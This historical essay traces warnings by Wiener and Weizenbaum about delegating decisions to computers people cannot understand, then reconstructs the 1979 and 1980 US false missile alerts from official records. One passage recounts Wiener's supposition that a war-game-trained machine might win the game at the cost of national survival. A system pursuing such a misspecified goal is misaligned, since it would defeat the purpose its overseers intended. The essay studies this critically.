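# Handing consequential decisions to computers that people no longer understand: the false nuclear alerts and bank failures of the 1980s

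## What was the worry, and who first stated it?

Since about 1960, critics of computing have warned that governments, armed forces and companies let computers make serious decisions when the people in charge can no longer understand what the machines are doing, or understand it only after the damage is done. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the warning its modern form in 1960, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum took it up in the 1970s. Neither had a famous accident to cite, but later failures provided examples. American missile-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet system did so in 1983. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York $23.6 billion in debt overnight.

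A program is the list of instructions that a computer carries out. Programmers write it, and operators, most of whom had no part in the writing, run the finished system from day to day, watching the screens, entering data and passing on results. A hardware fault is a broken physical part, such as a chip that puts out the wrong digit, and replacing the part fixes it. A software fault is a mistake in the instructions, so equipment that works properly still repeats the mistake whenever the same conditions recur. The 1980 alerts began with a hardware fault and the bank's trouble with a software fault, but an operator who sees a wrong number on a screen usually cannot tell from the number which kind of fault produced it.

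### Understanding, control and delegation

Writers on the subject often run three claims together:

- People do not understand the machine. In the strong version, no person or team can explain its behaviour well enough, or soon enough, to correct it. Rosenberg later studied machines of this sort under the name "incomprehensible systems".
- People cannot control the machine. Effective control means the ability to notice that a machine is wrong and to change what happens before the harm is done. A stop button alone does not provide it.
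- People have given the machine the decision. This is delegation: a computer's output settles what happens, either because a formal rule says so or because nobody has the time or knowledge to question it.

Any of the three can hold without the others. Most drivers could not explain how a gearbox works, but they can still stop their cars. An engineer may know exactly how a circuit breaker works but be unable to intervene in the fraction of a second it takes to trip. A payroll office that lets a computer set everyone's wages has delegated the job, but a clerk who knows the tax rules can check a payslip and correct it the next day.

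The remedies also differ. Better training or clearer programs might restore understanding, while control may require more sensors, slower procedures or a second source of information. Delegation depends only partly on rules about who decides. An officer may have the formal authority to decide but, with a few minutes and a single screen to go on, may in practice have nothing to add to what the screen shows. The danger lies in delegating decisions without keeping effective control, and failing to understand the system is one common way this happens.

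### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on its social consequences, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) credited the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler with the earlier prediction that machines might take control of mankind. But Wiener observed that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas the new ones did some thinking and communicating.

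He disputed the popular reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, and that people can therefore interrupt it or change its policy whenever they like. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program from the International Business Machines Corporation. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move with a fixed formula that gives numerical weights to pieces won or lost, mobility and other features of the position. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, calculates which weights would have fitted the wins best, and plays on with those. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it. The programmer had chosen the features, but the program had set the final weights, so he could not foresee how it would play.

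This refutes the idea that a program can produce only what its author foresaw. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people can always interfere, since a programmer who is losing at checkers can still switch off the computer. Wiener had a further argument against the second idea.

Wiener conceded that perhaps, in principle, people can eventually understand any machine they are able to build. But a machine may finish its task before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". To ward off a disaster, people's understanding therefore has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Wiener gave the example of a car, which may run into a wall before the driver has sensed the danger and reacted, even if the brakes work and the driver knows all about cars.

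Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action, in which people do something, perceive the result, and adjust. Having a means of changing the machine's course is therefore not enough, because people may lack the information they need to know when to use it. He compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nervous system in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because the muscles, tendons and organs do not signal the body's position. He warned that with a machine that handles its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

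Wiener then turned to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener imagined that the boy had to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom. Even though one of the books contained it, he might have drowned before he found it. Similarly, a documented remedy is no use to someone who can't find it in time.

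Wiener's least dramatic example is probably his most instructive. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anybody could have watched the bottles come off the line, but information about sales arrived too slowly to save him, so Wiener's argument does not depend on electronic speed as such. As a rule of thumb, people do not have effective control, whatever switches they have, if the time they need to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act is longer than the time in which the harm becomes irreversible. With missiles the harm may be minutes away, but the factory owner was ruined even though the harm took months.

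Wiener drew his best-known conclusion from this. When a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for people to step in once it has started, the outcome depends on the instructions they gave it beforehand. They had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and soon learns that his son has died in the factory machinery and that the company is sending £200 in consolation.

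Wiener applied all this to nuclear war in a single short passage. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to program the pushing of the button, and that simpler, non-learning automata were probably already involved. He gave no evidence for the second claim. He argued that a program could learn checkers from a record of real games, but nobody could train one on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The techniques of war would also change faster than experience could accumulate. Programmers would have to use war games instead, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won the game at the cost of national survival.

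Wiener's article offers little evidence. It relies on game-playing programs, a neurological disorder and some folk tales, and describes no case in which an institution had lost control of a computer. He also combined two separate dangers, machines that outrun the people watching them and machines that change their own policy by learning. The false alerts and the bank failure can test only the first, the argument about time and information, because neither the warning computers nor the bank's software learned from data.

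### Programs that outlive their programmers

Weizenbaum worked on computers for banks before joining MIT in 1963. He is best remembered for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. Diana ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, interviewed him for MIT's student newspaper seven months before the Bank of New York's failure. He told her that some 25 years earlier he had helped to design the Bank of America's computer system, by his account the first in American banking. One of the hard problems was getting a machine to handle paper cheques that customers had crumpled in their pockets. On whether he had worried about the social effects at the time, he said "Not in the slightest"; it was too much fun. By 1985 he regarded the computer as a conservative force. His argument, an informed guess, was that without it the growing number of cheques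 might have forced banks to decentralise or split up by region.

His first full statement of the worry, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), also appeared in *Science*. It distinguished programs that rest on an explicit theory from those that do not. Dendral and Mathlab were his examples of the first kind, since Dendral embodied a good deal of chemistry and Mathlab a good deal of applied mathematics. A user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer must, unless the program has a bug, be disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory, and can argue about that theory. Weizenbaum said that most of the programs governments and armed forces relied on for management had no such theory behind them. Their programmers had added one technique after another until the whole thing worked.

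Weizenbaum wrote that teams develop such a program over many years, and that most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work by the time it goes into service. As a result, no individual or small group can understand the system's inner workings any longer just when people begin to use it. He quoted Wiener's passage on late criticism and said that the situation Wiener foresaw had arrived.

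In Wiener's account, people's understanding lags behind the machine because it is fast or because it learns. Weizenbaum's programs could be slow and learn nothing, but the institution loses its understanding of them as staff leave and patches accumulate, and cannot count on regaining it. This mechanism is more ordinary, and it seems likelier in an office.

Weizenbaum argued that institutions therefore make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly. They also cannot change the rules, because anyone who substantially alters a program without understanding it will very likely stop it from working at all. His example was the operating system, the program that manages a computer's other programs. Nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, but nobody could substantially change them or do without them, because too many people had come to depend on them. That was merely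 inconvenient, but he feared the same condition in systems for choosing bombing targets in Vietnam and in the Pentagon's war games, though he gave no particulars of either.

The last step in Weizenbaum's argument was the moral claim that policy-makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand while believing that they still made them. As a result, "responsibility has altogether evaporated". Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by telling him "it is written", but a son could read what was written, imagine its author, and disagree. The big military systems had, in effect, no authors to disagree with.

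Taken literally, this claim is too strong. People who order a program and keep using it may still be responsible for relying on it, even if nobody understands it. Weizenbaum wrote in the same article that computer scientists answer for what they do and for its consequences. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford University, summarised the point in a more defensible form. He wrote that programs are often so complex that no person understands the basis for their decisions, and that managers and physicians therefore do not *feel* responsible for the results. Observation could support or undermine this psychological claim, but Weizenbaum asserted it in his 1972 article and offered no study of how people behave.

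Weizenbaum did cite one accident, on 11 September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once, whose instruments a satellite was monitoring. He wrote that a similar error in a military command system could launch a fleet of nuclear missiles, and that only censorship kept the public from knowing how many such events had already happened with non-nuclear weapons. The accident is good evidence that one programming error can affect many objects at once before anyone intervenes, but it is not evidence about missiles. Whether a similar error could launch them depends on whether a person stands between the computer and the launch, a question of delegation that Weizenbaum did not discuss. His claim about censorship cannot be checked as he stated it.

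### Decisions that no computer should make

Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* repeats the warning about programs too complex to understand, but its main argument is moral, and readers have confused the two ever since. Buchanan reduced the moral argument to three propositions: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be expressed in any language; and it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding people and empathizing with them.

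Zachary Loeb's *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (2021) describes Weizenbaum as asking whether computers should do certain things, rather than whether they could. He would have kept his objection even if engineers had removed the computers' mistakes. Accidents therefore cannot settle the matter for either side. A false alert shows that a warning system was unreliable on a given night. If it is wrong in itself to leave the killing of millions to a machine, it would be equally wrong with a machine that had never raised a false alert.

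The best-known attack on the book came from John McCarthy, head of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and a founder of the field. In a March 1976 draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to tell what he thought. The complaint has some merit. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years later, also found it sweeping and contradictory. McCarthy also listed what he took to be the book's main points. In the March draft, the list began with the charge that science has given people a mistaken picture of the world. In the version that Weizenbaum answered, it also included the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.

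Weizenbaum (1976) answered in April with *A Response to John McCarthy*. He denied having set any such limit on computers and quoted page 210 of his book, where he wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He did hold that a computer gets its knowledge through a different experience of the world from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain alien over a certain range of human affairs. He also accepted another point on McCarthy's list, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do: "Yes, that is genuinely a main point ..."

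Their test case was psychotherapy. Both men agreed that people should sometimes practise it, so McCarthy could not argue that nobody should do it. He saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. He feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects.

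McCarthy (1976) replied within two days in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He conceded some points, including a careless sentence about science as the main source of knowledge, but held firm on the central ones. He argued that people who are deaf, dumb and blind experience the world very unusually yet reach views surprisingly like everyone else's, so a difference of experience need not prevent a computer from understanding humans. This example is weaker than it looks, since those people have human bodies and human families. He asked how a poor graduate student could know which research Weizenbaum would call "obscene", a word Weizenbaum's book applied to some projects. He also asked whether it would be immoral even to try to write a psychiatric program, assuming it underwent medicine's customary tests for efficacy and side effects. Weizenbaum had no clear rule for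 which research was forbidden, and McCarthy was right to press him on it.

One of McCarthy's replies bears directly on missile warning and banking. He wrote that when the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are to blame, not rationality or logic. This is surely correct, but it assumes that somebody can find the wrong assumption. Weizenbaum had argued four years earlier that nobody could do so in the large patched systems, and McCarthy's reply did not address that argument. Much of the rest of the exchange was about the new left, the Defense Department and academic manners. McCarthy then reviewed Weizenbaum's book for *Physics Today*. The physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, protested to the magazine that choosing one of the book's own targets as its reviewer was "letting the wolf tend the sheep".

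Buchanan's review was calmer and more useful. He drew a standard for the competent manager from the book: one who understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He thought a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and let people question its assumptions. He preferred Wiener's later advice to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave the computer its own share. Weizenbaum never took up the proposal. In September 1976 he told Buchanan that the review was deep enough to need considerable thought and a carefully written answer, and that he would not find the time (Weizenbaum, 1976). Wiener's article contained an answer, at least for the fastest systems, which was that a manager who is able and willing to override a program can still learn too late that there is anything to override.

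The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), who thought parts of the book obscurantist, proposed using programs without fully understanding them. He expected that some problems could be solved only by programs that had grown beyond what any author could write out in detail. He wrote that people should treat such a program as an experiment and let experience validate it, rather than trust it merely because its designers had been clever. A bank can do that, up to a point, by running a new program on old transactions and comparing the results. Nobody can do it for a program that decides when to launch nuclear missiles because, as Wiener had pointed out in 1960, the experience needed to test it would probably leave no survivors to learn from it.

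## How did the US missile warning system come to report attacks that were not happening?

An intercontinental missile fired from the Soviet Union in 1980 would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast would have arrived sooner. The American warning system therefore had to detect a launch almost at once, report it to several headquarters, and still leave officers a few minutes to decide whether the report was real. On 9 November 1979, and on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, screens in some of those headquarters showed hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles that did not exist. On all four days, the false reports came from the computers and links that carried the sensors' data to the officers, not from the sensors themselves.

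The best public description of the system is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the June alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The report divides the system into sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication links that analyse the data and pass it on, and command posts where officers assess the warning and decide what to do.

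### From the sensors to the command posts

Infrared satellites would give the first sign of an attack, because they can detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Radars on the ground would then track the missile. The PAVE PAWS radars would track missiles from submarines off the east or west coast within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would track intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and another radar, PARCS, would pick them up near the end of their flight.

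The military uses the term "dual phenomenology" for checking a warning with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical signs. It works because few things other than a missile produce both signs. Some natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground look like a rocket motor on an infrared sensor, but radar would detect no missile.

Four command posts received the results:

- NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assessed missile warnings, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.
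- Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska.
- The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.
- Its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three, so an officer at SAC could compare two separate displays of a submarine attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD. BMEWS and the remaining radars reported only to NORAD, and the other posts saw only NORAD's processed version. If 2,020 missiles appeared at SAC under the heading of BMEWS, nobody there could check the radar data. An officer could only notice that the satellites, which should have detected the same missiles several minutes earlier, had detected nothing.

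### Three levels of conference

When any indication looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts discussed it in a formal call known as a warning conference. The lowest level, the missile display conference, involved only the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,622 of these calls in 1979 and 2,228 in the first half of 1980, or about twelve a day in 1980. Only 78 of the 1979 calls and 69 of the 1980 calls concerned something that might have threatened North America. Most of the rest happened because a sensor had picked up a harmless physical event or because technicians were moving or adjusting the sensors.

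If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off preliminary measures to help forces survive an attack. The senators listed four such conferences from 1979 and 1980. The first came on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a piece of a rocket, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. The second followed the simulated attack of 9 November. The third came in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine crew in training launched four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980) told the White House the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the possible landing area, or "fan", of one missile took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The fourth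 followed the alert of 3 June. The president would have joined the highest-level conference, the missile attack conference, but nobody had ever called one.

The warning chain had produced errors before these four cases. In 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive at George Washington University. In June 1978 a computer mistake in the PARCS system led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, thought an attack very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the sequence and the earlier ones should already have reported something.

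NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. They were estimating, because nobody had kept records of such errors before June 1980.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

Colonel William Odom, who wrote those notes, was military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. On 21 November 1979, in *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false alert twelve days earlier, for Carter to read "if only for the record". A test attack scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display. The system was designed to pass on any warning automatically, and it sent this one to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

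The staff at NORAD could not tell at once that the attack was spurious. David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wrote in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that the display had the signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. A good test scenario resembles a real attack, so the evidence that this one was false had to come from outside the display.

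Brown wrote that within sixty seconds officers at SAC and in the Pentagon, who had direct lines from the sensors, noticed things that could not be true of a real mass attack. Inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, which by Brown's account judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

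By then NORAD had launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off from Andrews Air Force Base, without the president or the defense secretary on board.

Accounts differ on whether any nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had been ordered to raise its alert level. Brown's account is probably better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks, in a top-secret paper, though he also wanted to show the president that the system had worked.

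The records also conflict over what NORAD believed. Its officers told Senator Hart in December that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with what the officers told Hart or with Brown's six minutes. If the headline is right, SAC and the Pentagon were better informed that day than NORAD, which was responsible for informing them.

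Staff were using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's main computers, known as the 427M system, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged that investigators could not reproduce the precise way this had happened. In March 1980 Lieutenant General James Hartinger told the Air Force chief of staff that he was not sure whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Newspapers reported, from Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

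After four months, NORAD knew what had entered the system but not how. Brown had already assured Carter that such a false alert could not happen again, because nobody was now allowed to connect the test computer to the main system without telling everyone concerned. That rule can work even if nobody knows the exact mechanism, provided that the connection was the route in.

NORAD was running simulated attacks on equipment that also handled real warnings. Its officers told Hart that they had recognised the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but that their superiors had refused for lack of funds. The Air Force had begun to replace NORAD's computers in 1968. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the new system came on line in 1979, the year of the false alert, but the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, did not expect it to reach even initial operating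 capability until November 1981. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

### Zeros that turned into twos

The alerts of 1980 had nothing to do with test scenarios. They came from a check on the telephone lines.

NORAD sent messages to the other command posts, and to the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, all day and night. Nearly always there was nothing to report, and the messages served only to show that the circuits were working. But they had the same format as a report of a real attack. Where a real report would give the number of missiles, the routine message had zeros. Hart and Goldwater traced the failure through the following steps:

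1. NORAD's computers analysed the sensor data and found no missiles.
2. A communications multiplexer, the device that put the results into message form for transmission, built a message with zeros in the missile counts.
3. A failing integrated circuit, or chip, in the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with twos.
4. The computers at the receiving post displayed the count automatically, so that 000 might appear as 002 or 200.

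The chip failed at random, affecting some posts' messages but not others' and changing different digits from one moment to the next. SAC might therefore see 2,000 missiles while the Pentagon saw six and Fort Ritchie saw 2,020.

NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because they received their information by another route, which did not pass through the multiplexer. Brown explained this to Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD also had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers, who were best placed to say that no missiles were coming, could not know what the other posts were receiving until one of them phoned. In Wiener's terms, they lacked feedback.

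Some of the false numbers contained digits other than 0 and 2. On 28 May the display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000. On 6 June the Pentagon's figure was six. In the usual ways of coding decimal digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, the smallest unit of data, while 6 and 9 each differ from 0 by two. A chip that usually corrupted one bit and occasionally two could have produced all the displays, but neither Brown nor the senators discussed the 9,000 or the six.

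After the first alert in June, Carter asked whether NORAD's two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the display. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, replied that they were connected, though the link had apparently not made both malfunction, and that nobody yet knew what had triggered the display. By 7 June Brown had narrowed the fault down to the multiplexer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) records that a task force of outside computer experts reviewed the whole system at NORAD on 11 and 12 June. The task force soon settled on one chip as the most likely cause.

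Engineers then found silver tarnish on the chip's pins. Texas Instruments, Ford Aerospace, a laboratory in Boulder and the chemists of the Air Force Academy examined it and all concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure, though Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip itself had. On 12 July, the National Security Archive notes, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

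The chip's price, 46 cents, has become the best-known fact about the affair. GAO officials were still citing it to Congress in 1985, along with lax test procedures. The Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design", which was probably more important than the chip.

Chip failures are common, but this one looked like a Soviet attack only because the messages used to check the line had the same format as attack reports, so one wrong digit changed "nothing to report" into "200 missiles".

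### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The table reconstructs the longest alert from three official accounts. Hart and Goldwater gave the order of events, and Brown gave Carter the missile counts and the minutes between them. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a set of talking points written by a NORAD officer that July, lists clock times. The table uses these times, converted to Washington time, and fills the gaps from the other two accounts.

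| Time (a.m.) | On the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 | Pentagon: missiles classed as no threat | No recorded action |
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC's staff ring NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sends its alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reports all clear |
| About 2:29 | SAC: display clears | SAC has the crews shut down engines but stay in their aircraft |
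| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 missiles from BMEWS | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:43 | Last false indications | NORAD turns off its output at some point in the next six minutes |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
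| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 2:54 | | NORAD formally reports no confidence in the warning |
| 2:57 | | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | | SAC ends its alert |

SAC started its engines within two minutes because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The officer did not have to believe the display, and Brown noted that SAC took this step even when it knew the data was ambiguous. This formal rule delegated a decision to the warning system, but only the decision to take a precaution that SAC could reverse, and did.

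The duty officer's decision at 2:49 to move up to a threat assessment conference is harder to understand. Hart and Goldwater wrote that all the command posts already thought the data wrong, and that he called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered survival measures of its own, including the takeoff of Pacific Command's airborne command post about eight minutes after the last false number had disappeared. The National Security Archive found that the aircraft stayed up for several hours.

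A second airborne command post also moved, though the senators, Brown and Budura all left this out. According to a Pentagon fact sheet of 4 June, which Brzezinski (1980) circulated the next day, the president's 747 at Andrews taxied into position for take-off. By then the submarine missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

The accounts disagree on several other points. Only the senators mention SAC's early call to NORAD. Brown wrote that NORAD gave its assessment after the threat assessment conference began, but according to Budura, NORAD judged the data false nine minutes before the conference. The senators put the Pacific take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, while Budura puts it three minutes before NORAD's formal report. Both accounts of the take-off can be right if the senators meant NORAD's earlier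 judgment.

Even the hour of the alert is uncertain. The senators put its start at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, while Budura puts it at 0525, which matches neither Washington time nor Greenwich time. The minutes nearly match, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in converting the hours.

Accounts differ most on how long the alert lasted. Brown told Carter it was about 30 minutes. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each of the June alarms had lasted about three. The smaller figure may come from officials who, according to NZPA-Reuter's news report *Second false 'alert'*, told reporters that three minutes passed before other information showed the alarms to be false. That matches the time between the first display at SAC and NORAD's all clear, but it leaves out the half-hour in which the numbers kept returning and officers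 kept responding.

### 6 June 1980: the fault returns

After the false alert of 3 June, NORAD's engineers added a software trap to catch the error if it recurred. They also set up all the computers as they had been that day, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. They reproduced the fault on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap did not stop the false data from going out.

SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed six and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon called a missile display conference. About a minute and a half after that, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and the conference ended at once. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

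Odom reported the same day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the incident had not led to a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post had not moved. The officers had evidently learned from the alert three days earlier. But SAC's rule had not changed, so crews ran to their bombers in response to a fault that NORAD was trying to trigger.

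Brown's memo to Carter, written the next day, mentions the failed trap but not the attempt to reproduce the error. A president who read only that memo would have thought the fault had come back on its own. The clock times differ here too. The senators put the first display at 3:38 p.m., and Budura puts it at 1949, which is 3:49 p.m. in Washington if he was using Greenwich time.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

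The most famous story about these alerts comes from Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. In a 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes, Gates retold what Brzezinski had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before he would call the president, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

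Gates blamed exercise tapes, so the Archive's 2012 collection dated the call to 9 November 1979. Brzezinski also remembered the call coming in November. He gave the date as 19 November in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, but there is no record of a false alert on that day.

Most of the other details fit 3 June 1980 better. That alert began just before 2:30 a.m. Washington time. The count at SAC jumped from 2 to 200 and then to 2,020, much like the rise in the story. Odom also listened to that night's conference. In a note later published by the National Security Archive, he wrote, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

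At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call about a warning from the Mount Hebo radar. In a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. He added that, strictly, the duty officer should have started a different call that would have included Brzezinski, and that the officers had considered doing so. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). But the alarm concerned a single missile heading for the sea, and Odom probably did not wake Brzezinski that night, since he explained the alarm to him in the memo.

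The June date also has problems. If Odom joined only when the threat assessment conference began at 2:49, he had eight minutes to make his three calls, and NORAD had already judged the data false. Brzezinski's notes on the incident from that week do not mention being woken. Most likely, Odom did call him on 3 June, and later retellings mistakenly gave the call the date and cause of the November alert. The evidence for the call is still only Brzezinski's memory and Gates's second-hand account, published sixteen years later.

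## What kept the false alerts from leading to war?

Senators Hart and Goldwater credited the trained officers who recognised that the computers had sent out wrong numbers and took no step that they could not reverse. "In a real sense the total system worked properly," they wrote in October 1980. They accepted that the United States could not do without its warning computers, but denied that the computers controlled the country. They also rejected any suggestion that it had come close to starting a nuclear war.

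Air Force personnel told the investigators that all the command posts had rejected the June data within minutes, for three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers did not fit any pattern that a missile attack would produce. And the posts were receiving different numbers, whereas a real attack would have looked much the same to all of them.

The only dependable clue was that the sensors had detected no missiles. A fault that put the same plausible number into every message would have removed the other two clues, and the realistic test scenario of November 1979 had nearly done so.

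Senators Hart and Goldwater were only partly reassured. Even after the officers had decided that the data was wrong, "there seemed to be an air of confusion", and the senators wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were still looking for the source of the bad data. They also asked, but did not answer, whether a checklist could cover every scenario and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the checklist and using their judgment.

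Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has reconstructed the June alerts from the same records and judges them more harshly. The alert of 3 June lasted another half-hour after NORAD's first all clear. The senators accepted that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident. Podvig thinks this was far too generous, because the officers were all convinced that the data was false and so didn't need even the missile display conference that came before it. In his view, they followed checklists that didn't cover a display nobody trusted or could explain. He also finds it hard to justify SAC's second alert, on 6 June, which continued for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended.

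The evidence supports the senators' view that nobody came close to launching, since nobody called the conference that would have brought in the president. Podvig asked instead whether the officers' disbelief determined what happened next, and for half an hour it largely did not.

That delay might have mattered, because each side could see the other's precautions even when they were reversible. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) notes that a single failed chip had led about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines, and that the Soviet Union might well have observed some of the preparations. If Soviet commanders had raised their own readiness in response, American officers would have had to interpret real activity as well as the false numbers. The Pentagon detected no such rise, but its officials would not rule out another false alert setting off a chain of alerts. According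 to the National Security Archive, the Soviet leadership had already complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings after the November 1979 alert.

### The odds that a warning is real

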